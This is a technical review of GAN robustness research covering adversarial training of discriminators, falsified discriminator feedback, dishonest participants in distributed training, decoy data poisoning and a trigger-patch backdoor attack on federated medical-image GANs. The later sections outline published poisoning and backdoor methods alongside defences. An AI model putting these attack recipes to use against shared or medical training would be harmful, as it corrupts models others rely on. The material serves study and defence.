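This moves x towards a point where the discriminator would rate it like an average fake. Fakes move in the same way towards a point where it would rate them like an average real image. There is no sign function, so a steeper discriminator produces a larger perturbation, and ε is a step size rather than a perturbation budget. The discriminator trains on the shifted images instead of the originals, while the generator trains as usual.

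Because δ is small, a Taylor expansion gives the value that the discriminator is now maximising on a real image:

$$g(D(x+\delta)) \approx g(D(x)) + \nabla_x g(D(x)) \cdot \delta = g(D(x)) \mp \varepsilon\, \|\nabla_x g(D(x))\|^2$$

Normally the real image scores above the average fake, so the sign is minus and DAT is a gradient penalty. If the real image scores below the average fake, the sign is plus, and the discriminator gains from a steeper slope. For example, with ε = 0.6 and a slope of 0.5, the term is 0.15. If the average fake score is c = −1.6, a real image with g = −0.2 counts as −0.35, and a misjudged one with g = −2.0 counts as −1.85. Li and colleagues call this adaptive because it restrains the discriminator where its scores are right and lets them change quickly where they are wrong.

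In the Dirac-GAN, the adaptive sign can keep DAT from converging. All real data in this model score 0, and the fake scores ψθ. As the two parameters circle the solution, the fake scores below the real data in two quarters of each lap and above them in the other two, so DAT alternates between damping the motion and driving it. Near the solution, with very small steps, the two effects cancel exactly and the parameters keep circling in a closed path. R1 or R2 would make the same model converge. A real GAN has many images on each side of the average at once, so the cancellation may be less complete, but the convergence proof for R1 and R2 does not cover DAT.

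Li and colleagues added DAT to three GANs on five datasets, and FID improved in all fifteen cases, by between 0.1% and 13.2%. For SNGAN, a GAN with spectral normalisation, FID fell from 19.75 to 17.93 on CIFAR-10 and from 27.26 to 24.10 on bedrooms. An ordinary DCGAN could not be trained on CIFAR-10 at learning rates of 0.001 and above, and DAT largely relieved this problem too.

Perturbing the fakes during the generator's update had the opposite effect and ruined training, with an FID of 309. Perturbing them in both networks' updates gave an FID of 292. Li and colleagues say that the perturbation breaks the gradient from which the generator learns. One plausible reason is that the perturbation has already pushed the fake towards a realistic score, so the generator receives the gradient for an image it did not produce, and its loss reflects an improvement that came from the perturbation.

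### Other ways to make the discriminator robust

Perturbing the generator's side is not always harmful. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Generative Adversarial Network*, perturb the latent vector instead of the finished picture, and in the direction that makes the generator's task harder:

$$\min_G \max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_z\left[\log\big(1 - D(G(z + r))\big) - \lambda \|r\|^2\right]$$

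The generator has to do well even on the least favourable latent vectors near those it draws. This requirement comes from a worst-case formulation in which each network is optimised against every distribution in a small Wasserstein ball, meaning every distribution reachable from the original by moving probability mass a limited distance. That problem is intractable, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with a separate perturbation r for each sample and a penalty λ‖r‖² on its size. They train the discriminator in the same way, on perturbed real and fake images.

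In their ablation, Zhang and colleagues used the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognises each generated image with confidence and the images cover many classes. For a DCGAN on CIFAR-10, the score rose from 5.70 to 5.80 with robust training of the generator alone, to 6.02 with robust training of the discriminator alone, and to 6.11 with both. Robust training of the discriminator helped more than that of the generator in three of the four GANs they tested. They also prove a tighter bound on the gap between performance on the training sample and on the full distribution, assuming the perturbation is small enough.

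*Rob-GAN* has a different aim, which is speed. Liu and Hsieh (2018), in *Rob-GAN*, run PGD on the real images of a conditional GAN before the discriminator receives them. Suppose the discriminator gives every fake a score near 0, and the generator wants to reach a score near 1 by changing its weights w. If L_D and L_G are the Lipschitz constants of the two networks, the change must satisfy

$$1 \lesssim L_D\, L_G\, \|w^{t+1} - w^{t}\|$$

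With a steep discriminator (a large L_D), a tiny change to the generator's weights may be enough to fool it. The generator can then succeed without having learned much, the discriminator learns to reject that change, and training continues in small steps. Liu and Hsieh conclude that fast training needs a robust discriminator. The inequality gives only the smallest change that could succeed, and doesn't show whether gradient descent finds it.

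Liu and Hsieh trained their GAN on 143 classes of ImageNet, and it converged three to seven times faster with the attack than without it. Its Inception Score overtook SNGAN's within 25 passes through the data at 64 × 64 pixels and within 50 at 128 × 128. Part of the improvement came from a new loss that doesn't require the discriminator to classify badly made fakes. They tested the old and new losses, each with and without the attack, and found that both changes helped the final system. Under attack on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, the discriminator also classified more images correctly (57.4%) than a network adversarially trained without a generator (53.7%).

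The clearest theoretical argument is in Zhou and Krähenbühl (2019), in *Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled*. Let ℓ(G) be the value of the game when G faces its best discriminator, D_G. Suppose that shifting each generated image by less than δ changes the discriminator's loss by less than τ on average. If G + u is the generator with its images shifted in this way, D_G is still available against it, though some other discriminator may do better. Therefore

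$$\ell(G) - \ell(G+u) \le L(G, D_G) - L(G+u, D_G) < \tau$$

The terms for real images cancel in the middle expression because only the generated images have changed. Swapping G and G + u gives the same bound in the other direction. A small change to the generator's images therefore cannot cause a sudden jump in its objective, whichever GAN loss is used. Theorists had previously attributed this smoothness to the Wasserstein loss in particular.

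To get such a discriminator, Zhou and Krähenbühl subtract λ times a consistency regulariser from its objective:

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_z \max_{\|v\| < \delta} \big(D(G(z)) - D(G(z) + v)\big)^2$$

The regulariser only penalises changes in the score, so nobody has to choose a label for an altered picture. For small δ in the ℓ2 norm, the maximum squared change is about δ²‖∇D‖², which makes the regulariser approximately R2 with γ = 2λδ². The two are identical in the Dirac-GAN, where the discriminator is a straight line. This is consistent with Zhou and Krähenbühl's test, in which the Dirac-GAN converged only with the regulariser.

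A stronger version compares the features in the discriminator's second-to-last layer instead of the final score. Zhou and Krähenbühl tested it against a gradient penalty, random noise and no regularisation in 55 randomly chosen set-ups on CIFAR-10. The feature version gave the best FID in 37 set-ups and the worst in 3, while training without regularisation gave the best in 1 and the worst in 39.

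### Does adversarial noise cause the instability?

All five papers report better images after robust training, and three of them, on AS-GAN, DAT and *Rob-GAN*, present adversarial examples as a cause of slow or unstable training. The better scores aren't enough to show this, because each method also flattens the discriminator, which helps for a reason unrelated to adversarial noise. The Dirac-GAN, for example, has in effect one pixel, so it can't contain a hidden pattern spread over thousands of inputs. Its training still circles the solution without settling unless a penalty flattens the discriminator.

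Liu and colleagues ran two useful controls. Updating the discriminator twice on the same real images, with no perturbation, gave about the same result as the baseline, so the extra update alone does not help. Replacing the computed perturbation with Gaussian noise gave a slightly worse FID than the baseline. They conclude that the direction of the perturbation is the key factor.

The second control is weak because it matches the perturbation's size but not its effect on the discriminator's score. On a linear discriminator with 3,072 inputs (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image) and weights of equal size, a perturbation aligned with the weights moves the score about 55 times as far as random noise of the same size per input. Adding noise at 1/255 is therefore close to adding none. A fairer comparison would use noise strong enough to move the score as far as the perturbation does.

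Zhou and Krähenbühl's results come closer to that, because they tuned the settings separately for each method. With the original GAN loss, their FIDs were:

| Regularisation | CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.25 | 34.63 |
| Random noise on the images | 32.28 | 14.23 |
| Gradient penalty | 30.22 | 19.61 |
| Consistency regulariser | 24.06 | 12.04 |

On faces, random noise alone achieved 90% of the improvement, so most of the benefit on that dataset doesn't depend on finding the discriminator's weak directions. On CIFAR-10, noise achieved only about a fifth of the improvement, so the adversarial explanation could account for more of it there. Zhang and colleagues also tried random noise on CIFAR-10 and found that it changed the Inception Score by at most 0.06 in either direction.

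The sizes of these gains are also uncertain. Li and colleagues built their comparison on Zhou and Krähenbühl's published code. With the original loss on CIFAR-10, the consistency regulariser improved FID only from 30.20 to 29.37, while the ordinary gradient penalty reached 27.80, AS-GAN 27.24 and DAT 26.98. The original paper had ranked the regulariser above the gradient penalty. The 0.26 gap between AS-GAN and DAT is too small to be strong evidence that DAT is better.

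To test the causal claim directly, researchers could score a fake before and after a generator update using a second, separately trained discriminator. A true improvement should raise both discriminators' scores, whereas a pattern fitted to the first discriminator's weights should raise the second's score less, if at all. It would also help to know whether adversarial examples become common before or after training goes wrong. The *ROAD* experiments came closest to the test with a second discriminator by swapping the random mixing, but they did so late in training, with a discriminator that had started to overfit.

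The evidence supports a modest version of the claim that a generator misleads its own discriminator. Discriminators are easy to fool, the generator follows the same gradient as an attacker, and robust training usually improves the images. It is still unclear how much of the training instability comes from adversarial noise and how much from the discriminator's slope being too steep.

### Is it enough to protect the real images?

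Liu and colleagues think that adversarial training on real images is nearly enough. Since the generator supplies unlimited fakes, they argue, the discriminator is already less vulnerable on that side. They tested this on a DCGAN, and Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on SNGAN with their own attack:

| Images perturbed in the discriminator's training | FID, Liu and colleagues | Seconds per pass through the data | FID, Li and colleagues |
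|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.60 | 19.8 | 19.75 |
| Real only | 26.54 | 26.4 | 19.48 |
| Fake only | not tested | not tested | 19.64 |
| Real and fake | 26.24 | 30.6 | 17.93 |

(Liu and colleagues don't name the dataset for this comparison, but the first two FIDs match their results for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The SNGAN figures are for CIFAR-10.)

Perturbing only the real images brought 87% of the full improvement in the DCGAN but only 15% in SNGAN. In the DCGAN, perturbing the fakes as well added 16% to the training time for a gain of 0.3. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the experiments differ in network, attack and data, and SNGAN's spectral normalisation already limits the slope everywhere. But they show that perturbing only the real images is not always enough.

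Other results also suggest that ordinary training does not protect the discriminator on fakes. In Li and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, attacks on fakes took slightly fewer steps than attacks on real images (3.2 against 3.88), although such protection should have made fakes harder to attack. After DAT, attacks took 37.36 steps on fakes and 7.44 on real images, so the fakes had far more room for improvement. The generator in that test had not converged, which may have made its images unusually easy to attack. Zhou and Krähenbühl regularised the discriminator only on generated images and still obtained large gains.

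Protection at the training images may not extend even to other real images. Liu and Hsieh measured the slope of an image classifier during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The slope settled at a low value at the training images but kept growing at the test images. A discriminator trained on a limited set of real images could behave the same way.

Protecting the real images is sometimes enough, but not always. The strongest evidence comes from the R1 penalty, which is close to AS-GAN's extra step. StyleGAN2 manages with R1 alone, but Huang and colleagues needed R2 as well in their StackedMNIST runs. They cite earlier studies that trace the exploding gradients on generated images to a discriminator that has memorised the real ones. With both penalties, the discriminator's average squared slope stayed about the same on real and generated images, even early in training. AS-GAN itself was not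 tested this way.

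## What happens when the discriminator's feedback is falsified?

In ordinary training, a generator receives the discriminator's actual output. Xu, Li and Jegelka (2019) studied what happens when someone tampers with that output in *Robust GANs against Dishonest Adversaries*. In their model, the discriminator trains normally on real and generated images, but an adversary changes its scores before they reach the generator, which is trained as if they were genuine. The simplest adversary replaces D(x) with 1 − D(x) with probability p. At p = 0.1, if the discriminator rates a generated image 5% likely to be real, there is a one in ten chance that the score is reported to the generator as 95%.

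### Why rare flips can make collapse optimal

The flips do not affect the discriminator's own training, so the best discriminator is still D* = p_data/(p_data + p_G). The generator's objective becomes a mixture of true and flipped scores:

$$J(G) = (1-p)\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\log D^*] + \mathbb{E}_{G}[\log(1-D^*)]\right\} + p\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\log(1-D^*)] + \mathbb{E}_{G}[\log D^*]\right\}$$

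The first bracket is the ordinary value of the game, 2·JSD − log 4. The second differs from it only in having D* and 1 − D* swapped, and the ratio of these two is p_data/p_G. Collecting the terms gives

$$J(G) = 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\|p_G) - \log 4 - p\left[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\|p_G) + \mathrm{KL}(p_G\|p_{\text{data}})\right]$$

KL(a‖b), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(a/b) over samples from a. Because of the minus sign, the generator now gains by moving away from the data. The Jensen-Shannon term can penalize it by at most log 4, or about 1.39, but the KL terms have no upper limit, and KL(a‖b) is infinite if a produces something that b never does. So for any p above zero, a generator that leaves out part of the data can push J to minus infinity, while the correct generator only reaches −log 4. Xu and colleagues conclude that the standard GAN is not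 robust even if the feedback is rarely falsified.

### An example with two digits

The lemma is about the lowest possible value of J, and a generator may have to collapse very far before it gains anything. Suppose half the training images are 0s and half are 1s. The generator draws both digits perfectly but makes a 0 only with probability ε (here a share of the output, not a perturbation budget). The two KL terms then add up to

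$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\varepsilon\right)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

For p = 0.1, the balance works out as follows:

| Share of 0s, ε | Cost, 2·JSD | Gain from flips | J compared with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.355 | 0.187 | +0.168 |
| 0.1% | 0.425 | 0.345 | +0.080 |
| 0.01% | 0.431 | 0.460 | −0.030 |

Collapse scores better than the correct answer only when ε is below about 1.8 in 10,000, or one 0 in roughly 5,500 images. As ε approaches zero, the penalty for collapse levels off at (3/2)·log(4/3) ≈ 0.43 while the gain grows like (p/2)·log(1/ε), so the break-even point is close to (3/4)^(3/p), which is about 3 × 10⁻³⁸ for p = 0.01. A generator that starts near the correct answer would also have to score worse on its own objective before it could improve.

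This barrier disappears at higher flip rates. For small departures from the data, 2·JSD is about a quarter of the sum of the two KL terms, so the change in J is proportional to 1/4 − p. When p is above 0.25, J falls as the generator moves away from the data, so matching the data is not even a local minimum.

Distributions that do not overlap behave very differently. If the generator makes no 0s, or makes images that could never occur in the data, at least one KL term is infinite, even at p = 0.01. Real GANs are closer to this case, because images fill so little of pixel space that real and generated ones hardly overlap. But J is then minus infinity for nearly every generator, including one whose images are almost right, so it no longer indicates which generators training will lead to.

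### What the generator's gradient does

The lemma also assumes that the discriminator adjusts perfectly to every candidate generator, and that the generator's update accounts for this adjustment. In practice, the software holds D fixed while it updates G. In honest training this doesn't change the gradient, because D* maximizes V, so a small change in D has no first-order effect on V. But D* doesn't maximize the flipped objective, so holding D fixed gives a different gradient in that case.

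With D fixed, the expected loss on a fake image is (1 − p)·log(1 − D) + p·log D. Its derivative with respect to the discriminator's raw score is simply

$$p - D$$

The generator moves against this derivative. This raises the score, as it should, when D is above p, but lowers it when D is below p, so the discriminator rates the picture as less realistic. For a fake with D = 0.01, unfalsified feedback gives a derivative of −0.01. Flipping a tenth of the scores changes it to +0.09, which is nine times as large and has the wrong sign.

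The danger is therefore greatest when the discriminator is confident, as it often is early in training. Near the correct answer, D is about 0.5, so the average gradient still points the right way for any p below 0.5. This holds even for p between 0.25 and 0.5, where moving away from the correct answer would improve the lemma's objective.

Falsified feedback does much less harm when the generator maximises log D, the alternative loss that most implementations use. The same calculation gives a derivative of 1 − p − D for the quantity being maximised. With p = 0.1, a fake with D = 0.01 gets a derivative of 0.89 instead of 0.99, so the generator still moves in the right direction. Xu and colleagues used the original loss in their standard GAN, so their experiments do not test this.

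### Losses that survive false scores

Their remedy is to replace the logarithm with an increasing function f that is odd around 0.5, meaning that f(1 − D) = −f(D). The simplest example is f(D) = D − 0.5. A flip then only reverses the sign of the feedback, and the average is

$$(1-p)\,f(D) + p\,f(1-D) = (1-2p)\,f(D)$$

If an attacker flips the discriminator's feedback with probability p, the generator receives, on average, 80% of the true signal at p = 0.1 and 20% at p = 0.4. The average signal is zero at p = 0.5 and points in the wrong direction above that. This holds for any discriminator and any generator.

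Xu and colleagues also consider adversaries that choose at random among several distortions of the score. They call an adversary "mostly honest" if it passes on the true score more than half the time. They prove two theorems about such adversaries, assuming an optimal discriminator. If the generator uses an odd loss and the discriminator keeps the logarithm, the generator recovers the data distribution, provided that each distortion leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and meets some further conditions. If both networks use odd losses, the generator recovers the distribution whatever the distortions are.

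The second theorem has a short proof. With an odd loss, the discriminator maximises the total of f(D(x))·(p_data(x) − p_G(x)) over all images. Its best strategy is to score 1 wherever real images are denser and 0 wherever fakes are denser. Let h be the probability of honest feedback. The worst possible lie about a score of 1 is to report 0, which contributes −f(1). The average feedback where real images are denser, call it a, is therefore at least

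$$h\,f(1) - (1-h)\,f(1) = (2h-1)\,f(1)$$

This is positive when h is above one half. By the same argument, b, the average feedback where fakes are denser, is at most −(2h − 1)·f(1). The excess of real images in the first region equals the excess of fakes in the second, and both equal the total variation distance between the two distributions. The generator's objective is therefore (a − b) times that distance, which is zero only when the distributions match.

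The result does not depend heavily on unlimited generator capacity. False feedback changes only the positive factor a − b, so the best generator a limited network can represent is the same with or without the attack.

The assumption that the discriminator is optimal is more serious. Arjovsky and Bottou show that an optimal discriminator that outputs only 0 and 1 is flat almost everywhere, so it gives the generator no gradient. Training works only because real discriminators are not optimal, and the theorem does not cover those. A distortion that stays between 0 and 1 can also have a very steep slope. For example, ½ + ½·sin(1000D) meets the theorem's conditions but has slopes of up to 500. Even if it were applied only a tenth of the time, its gradient could outweigh the gradient from the undistorted feedback.

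### The link to label noise and Wasserstein losses

Research on mislabelled training data had already identified this kind of symmetry. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) shows that random label flips at any rate below one half do not change which classifier minimises a linear loss, and that linear loss is essentially the only convex loss with this property. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, extend the uniqueness result to many classes. They also note that the gradients of bounded losses of this type can become very small and slow down training. The loss D − 0.5 has the same problem, since its gradient with respect to the raw score is D(1 − D), which is about 0.01 for a fake with D = 0.01.

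The Wasserstein GAN avoids this by using a linear loss on the raw score. If an adversary reverses the sign of that score with probability p, the generator again gets, on average, 1 − 2p times the honest signal. Xu and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why Wasserstein GANs work well. But their guarantee does not carry over completely, because the proof requires a limit on how harmful the false feedback can be. If an adversary multiplies the critic's score by −100 a tenth of the time, the generator gets an average of 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 times the honest signal.

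### Experiments with flipped scores

Xu and colleagues first trained GANs on points from eight clusters arranged in a circle, with flip rates of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. In their example runs, the odd losses recovered all eight clusters even at a flip rate of 0.4, while the standard GAN did not. They trained for 50,000, 100,000 and 180,000 steps at the three rates, respectively. Learning generally took longer with more flips, as expected from the factor 1 − 2p.

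For handwritten digits, Xu and colleagues used a more varied attack, in which the adversary reported 1 − D, √D or D², each with probability 0.1, and the true score otherwise. With no attack and no limit on the discriminator's weights, both kinds of GAN produced all ten digits equally often. Under attack, the GAN with an odd loss still worked, but the standard GAN appeared to collapse to a single output. Xu and colleagues see this result as confirming their lemma, though the reversed gradient on confidently rejected fakes could also explain it.

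They then varied the weight clipping limit, with ten runs per setting. The odd losses worked over a wide range of limits. On the digits, the standard GAN under attack failed completely whenever the limit was above 0.1. Tighter clipping helped it, and on the clusters a limit of 0.05 kept the discriminator's outputs near 0.5. That fits the p − D formula, because the average gradient has the right sign as long as the outputs stay above p. But clipping too tightly left the discriminator too weak to give the generator a useful training signal.

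Odd loss functions remove the usual sign of convergence, a discriminator score that settles at 0.5. When real and generated images are equally likely, any score is optimal, and in one successful run the discriminator settled at about 0.85.

The only test on colour photographs, which used CIFAR-10, involved no attack. The best of three odd losses with a gradient penalty reached an Inception Score of 7.93, compared with 7.86 for WGAN-GP, a difference within the reported margins of error. The test shows that such losses need not lower image quality, but not whether they protect a GAN of that size.

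### Noise added for privacy

Some developers alter the feedback themselves, to protect the people in the training data. *A Unified View of Differentially Private Deep Generative Modeling* (2023) describes a group of methods that do this between the critic and the generator. One of them is GS-WGAN, from Chen, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *GS-WGAN*. It shortens the gradient g for each generated image to a length of at most 1 and adds random noise:

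$$\hat{g} = \mathrm{clip}(g, 1) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise limits how much the trained generator can reveal about any single training image. With σ = 1, the noise over the 784 pixels of a digit has a length of about 28, far longer than the signal. But it averages out to zero, while flipped scores under the original loss can push the generator consistently in the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues chose a Wasserstein loss because its gradients have a length near 1, so shortening them loses little information. With an ordinary GAN loss, they measured lengths of 12 ± 10.

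Privacy still reduces image quality. GS-WGAN reached an FID of 61.34 on handwritten digits, compared with 179.16 for an earlier method that adds noise to the discriminator's weight updates instead. *Private GANs, Revisited* (Bie, Kamath and Zhang, 2023) attributes much of the earlier method's failure to an imbalance in training, where noise slowed the discriminator but not the generator and led to mode collapse. Taking 50 discriminator steps per generator step instead of one lowered FID from 205.3 to 18.5 with the same privacy guarantee. The discriminator had given poor feedback because it had learned too little, and training it more largely fixed the problem.

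### False feedback in shared training

An attacker has the best opportunity when several organisations train one generator without pooling their data. Hardy, Le Merrer and Sericola (2018) designed MD-GAN for this kind of training. A central server holds the generator, and each participant keeps a discriminator and its own images. The server sends out generated pictures, the participants return the gradient for each one, and the server combines these gradients to update the generator. Hardy and colleagues warned that a participant's discriminator could "lie", but they tested only crashes, in which participants stop responding.

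If the server averages the gradients, one dishonest participant can reverse the generator's update even when all the others are honest. Suppose nine of ten participants send the same gradient g. If the tenth sends −g, the average is 0.8g, just as in the flipping model at p = 0.1. If the tenth sends −19g, the average is −g.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2022) measured a milder case in *Attacks and Defenses for Free-Riders in Multi-Discriminator GAN*. Free-riders have no data and want the finished generator without contributing, so they send gradients from randomly initialised, untrained discriminators. Adding five free-riders to five honest participants raised the FID on handwritten digits from 76.98 to 99.67. When participants also swapped discriminators, it rose from 74.05 to 104.43, because a swap could replace a trained network with a useless one. These GANs used WGAN-GP, so a Wasserstein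 loss did not prevent the damage.

Their defence sends every participant the same 500 generated images and compares the returned scores with those of an untrained discriminator on the server. On CIFAR-10 it found every free-rider and wrongly excluded nobody. With five free-riders and no swapping, the defence improved FID from 95.67 to 85.96, compared with about 78 without free-riders. But the free-riders initialised their networks the same way as the server's reference and did not try to avoid detection. A participant who returned honest scores in the check and false gradients during training would pass the check.

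*Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) covers participants who may send anything. Its methods replace the plain average with one that limits the influence of outliers, and some versions add random checks of the participants' calculations. Such defences need an honest majority. In a CIFAR-10 test with two hostile participants out of ten, the checks improved FID, most clearly against an attack that hides small shifts within the normal variation between honest updates. Tupitsa and colleagues ran each setting only once, and their guarantees for the checks assume that all participants draw on the same data distribution, which may not hold for hospitals with different patients.

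A malicious discriminator can also plant a hidden trigger, as *Backdoor Attack is a Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022) describes for medical images. The experiments with free-riders and hostile participants were all laboratory simulations, so they do not show how often anyone falsifies feedback in real shared training.

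## How much poisoned training data does it take to spoil a GAN?

The answer depends on what counts as spoiled, since even an ideal GAN reproduces the poisoned share of its training data. In one experiment, decoys making up 10% to 20% of the data clearly worsened some GANs but left others almost unaffected. In another, altering a quarter of the images ruined the generator. Corrupting a single class can take much less poisoned data. When attackers mislabelled about 1% of the images and gave them extra weight in training, one class was badly degraded while the overall FID hardly changed.

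FID is a poor alarm for small amounts of poison, even when the owner has clean images to compare with. Suppose the classifier behind the score computes only one feature per image, with mean 0 and variance 1 for real images and mean 4 and variance 1 for poisoned ones. A generator that perfectly reproduces a mixture with a poisoned share q then has

$$\mathrm{FID} = 16q^2 + \left(\sqrt{1 + 16q(1-q)} - 1\right)^2$$

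The score is 0.007 when 1% of the training data is poisoned, 0.48 at 10% and 1.43 at 20%. Raising the poisoned share from 1% to 10% multiplies the score by about 64.

### Decoys for the discriminator

Rudavskyy and Miri (2022), in *Resilience of GANs against Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether specially made images do more damage than the same amount of ordinary rubbish. They compare the discriminator to a teacher and the generator to a student, and try to make the teacher give bad lessons. They used two kinds of decoy:

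- **Early-epoch decoys** start as crude pictures from a GAN that has trained for only one or two passes through the data. The attacker uses PGD to make a discriminator score them as real. The aim is for the victim's discriminator to overrate unfinished work, so that the generator stops improving too soon.
- **Downgrade decoys** start as genuine training images. The attacker uses PGD to make a discriminator score them as fake, hoping that the victim's discriminator will undervalue good pictures.

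PGD needs a discriminator, but the victim's does not exist yet when the attacker plants the data. Rudavskyy and Miri therefore trained their own GAN with similar settings and used its trained discriminator. The perturbation has to work on the victim's discriminator, which starts from random weights and changes throughout training.

Downgrade decoys closely resemble the shifted real images in AS-GAN's extra training step. That step improved the GAN at small perturbation budgets but harmed it at a larger one, so the same kind of image can strengthen or damage a discriminator, depending partly on the size of the perturbation.

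Rudavskyy and Miri set ε to 1.0 on images scaled from −1 to 1. They define PGD with an ℓ∞ limit, which would let every pixel move by half the distance from black to white. An ℓ2 limit of 1.0 would allow a typical change of only about 0.036 per pixel in a 28 × 28 image, less than 2% of the range. They describe the objects in the downgrade decoys as still recognisable under a regular noise pattern, which they consider easy to identify as malicious. This fits the ℓ∞ limit, so the change was probably large and plainly visible. They think early-epoch decoys are easier to conceal, but only in the sense that a person might take them for faulty images and not suspect an attack.

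Rudavskyy and Miri tested four types of GAN: a conditional GAN (CGAN), a version of it that also predicts the class of each image (AC-GAN), a Wasserstein GAN with weight clipping (WGAN) and one with a gradient penalty (WGAN-GP). They trained each type on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing pictures in the same format. Decoys made up 10% or 20% of the data. With two kinds of decoy, this gives 32 settings, and they ran each one 50 times.

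They counted an attack as successful only if its FID was clearly worse than that of two baselines: a GAN trained on clean data, and a GAN trained on data containing the crude early images without the PGD step. The second baseline shows how much damage low-quality images do on their own. "Clearly worse" meant that the middle half of the attack's 50 scores did not overlap with the middle half for either baseline. They chose this criterion, which is stricter than the usual 5% significance test, because differences that passed the usual test were not visible in the generated images.

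The attack succeeded in 13 of the 32 settings:

| GAN | MNIST, successes out of 4 | Fashion-MNIST, successes out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| CGAN | 0 | 0 |
| AC-GAN | 3 | 1 |
| WGAN | 1 | 0 |
| WGAN-GP | 4 | 4 |

The attack worked in every setting only against WGAN-GP. Across the other three types, it worked in 5 of 24 settings. Rudavskyy and Miri suggest that more complex loss functions are more vulnerable, but four types of GAN are too few to establish this. Their test is also more likely to find damage in GANs whose scores vary little between runs, because a small shift is then enough to separate the two groups. WGAN-GP is known for steady training, so this could partly explain its poor result. The decoys for the two conditional GANs also came from only one of the ten classes, which makes the comparison with the Wasserstein GANs less direct.

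### Filtering out the decoys

Rudavskyy and Miri then considered a defender who filters the data before training. Their filter, Defense-GAN, uses a generator trained on clean images. It searches for the latent vector that generates the closest match to each image it checks, and flags the image as suspicious if the two still differ greatly. They treated losing 20% to 30% of the dataset to false alarms as acceptable.

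After filtering, the attack still counted as successful in three settings, all with WGAN-GP on Fashion-MNIST: early-epoch decoys at 10% and 20% poisoning, and downgrade decoys at 20%. At 20%, the median FID was 119 for plain rubbish, 124 for downgrade decoys and 130 for early-epoch decoys. The perturbed decoys therefore had an FID at most 9% higher than plain rubbish, which requires no attack to make.

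These figures are projections. Retraining the GANs on filtered data would have taken too many resources, so Rudavskyy and Miri assumed that FID rises linearly with the number of decoys and scaled down the earlier results. If FID curves upwards, as in the one-feature example, the projections overstate the damage from the remaining decoys. The filter may also have performed better than it would in practice, because its generator came from the same GAN that had produced the decoys and had been trained on the full clean dataset. A real defender with that much clean data might not need the suspect images.

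Rudavskyy and Miri put the minimum share of early-epoch decoys needed to spoil a GAN at 10% of the training data. WGAN-GP failed at 10%, the smallest share they tested, so its threshold may be lower.

### One poisoned hospital

A hospital that wants to train a GAN may have too few images and no permission to share them. Federated learning lets several hospitals train one together without sharing images. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own images and sends the resulting weights to a server, which averages them and returns the average for the next round. In the federated GAN that Ruinan Jin and Xiaoxiao Li attacked in *Backdoor Attack is a Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022), only the generators' weights go to the server. The discriminators stay in the hospitals because they train directly on patients' images, which someone might be able to reconstruct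 from the discriminators' gradients.

Jin and Li simulated four hospitals with 1,000 photographs of skin lesions each, at 256 × 256 pixels. One hospital pasted the same 16 × 16 square of random colours into the bottom right corner of all its images. The square covered only 0.39% of an image, but a quarter of all the training images carried it. The attack raised the shared generator's FID from 121.76 to 393.86 and left its images fully corrupted. Jin and Li call this a backdoor attack because the square resembles the triggers used against image classifiers. Unlike a usual backdoor, it makes the generator fail all the time, not only when a trigger is present.

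The square gives the malicious hospital's discriminator an easy way to recognise real images. Its loss fell almost to zero at the start of training, and a discriminator that separates real from fake so easily gives the generator little useful feedback. Averaging then spreads the damage from the local generator to the other hospitals. In principle, the local generator could learn to draw the square, and the discriminator could then no longer use it to tell real images from fake ones. One possible reason it did not is that each round mixes its weights with those of three generators that have never trained against the square.

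Jin and Li tested two defences. In the server's defence, every hospital reports its generator's loss along with its model weights. After ten rounds, the server starts checking for unusual losses with an isolation forest, which splits the values at random and flags those that become separated after few splits. Each time the server flags a hospital, it multiplies that hospital's weight in the average by 0.9 to the power of the number of flags so far. Five flags reduce the weight to 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, of its original value. If the server has flagged none of the other three hospitals, the malicious hospital's share of the average falls from 25% to 6% after five flags and to 0.1% after ten.

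The other defence takes place in the hospitals, which replace the standard GAN loss with WGAN-GP. The results also include the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a score that, like FID, compares real and generated images but is better suited to small datasets:

| Set-up | FID | KID × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, standard loss | 121.76 | 70.22 |
| Attack, no defence | 393.86 | 454.52 |
| Attack, server's defence | 131.72 | 78.04 |
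| Attack, WGAN-GP | 110.40 | 62.09 |
| Attack, both defences | 102.53 | 54.67 |

The two defences combined gave better scores than the original GAN had without an attack. Jin and Li think the more stable loss probably explains this. They did not report scores for WGAN-GP without an attack, so the table does not show how much damage remained.

With WGAN-GP alone, some generated images still showed the coloured square, which disappeared only when the server's defence was added. As in the poisoned Dirac-GAN, training was stable but the generator still learned the poison. This may also explain why WGAN-GP helped here but did so badly against Rudavskyy and Miri's decoys.

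In *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis*, Jin and Li (2023) repeated the attack on conditional GANs and extended it to chest X-rays, using a white square as the patch. They varied the patch from 0.39% to 6.25% of the image area. A larger patch did not always do more damage, plausibly because even the smallest one lets the discriminator recognise the real images. The most harmful patch was 32 × 32 pixels for skin lesions and 64 × 64 for X-rays.

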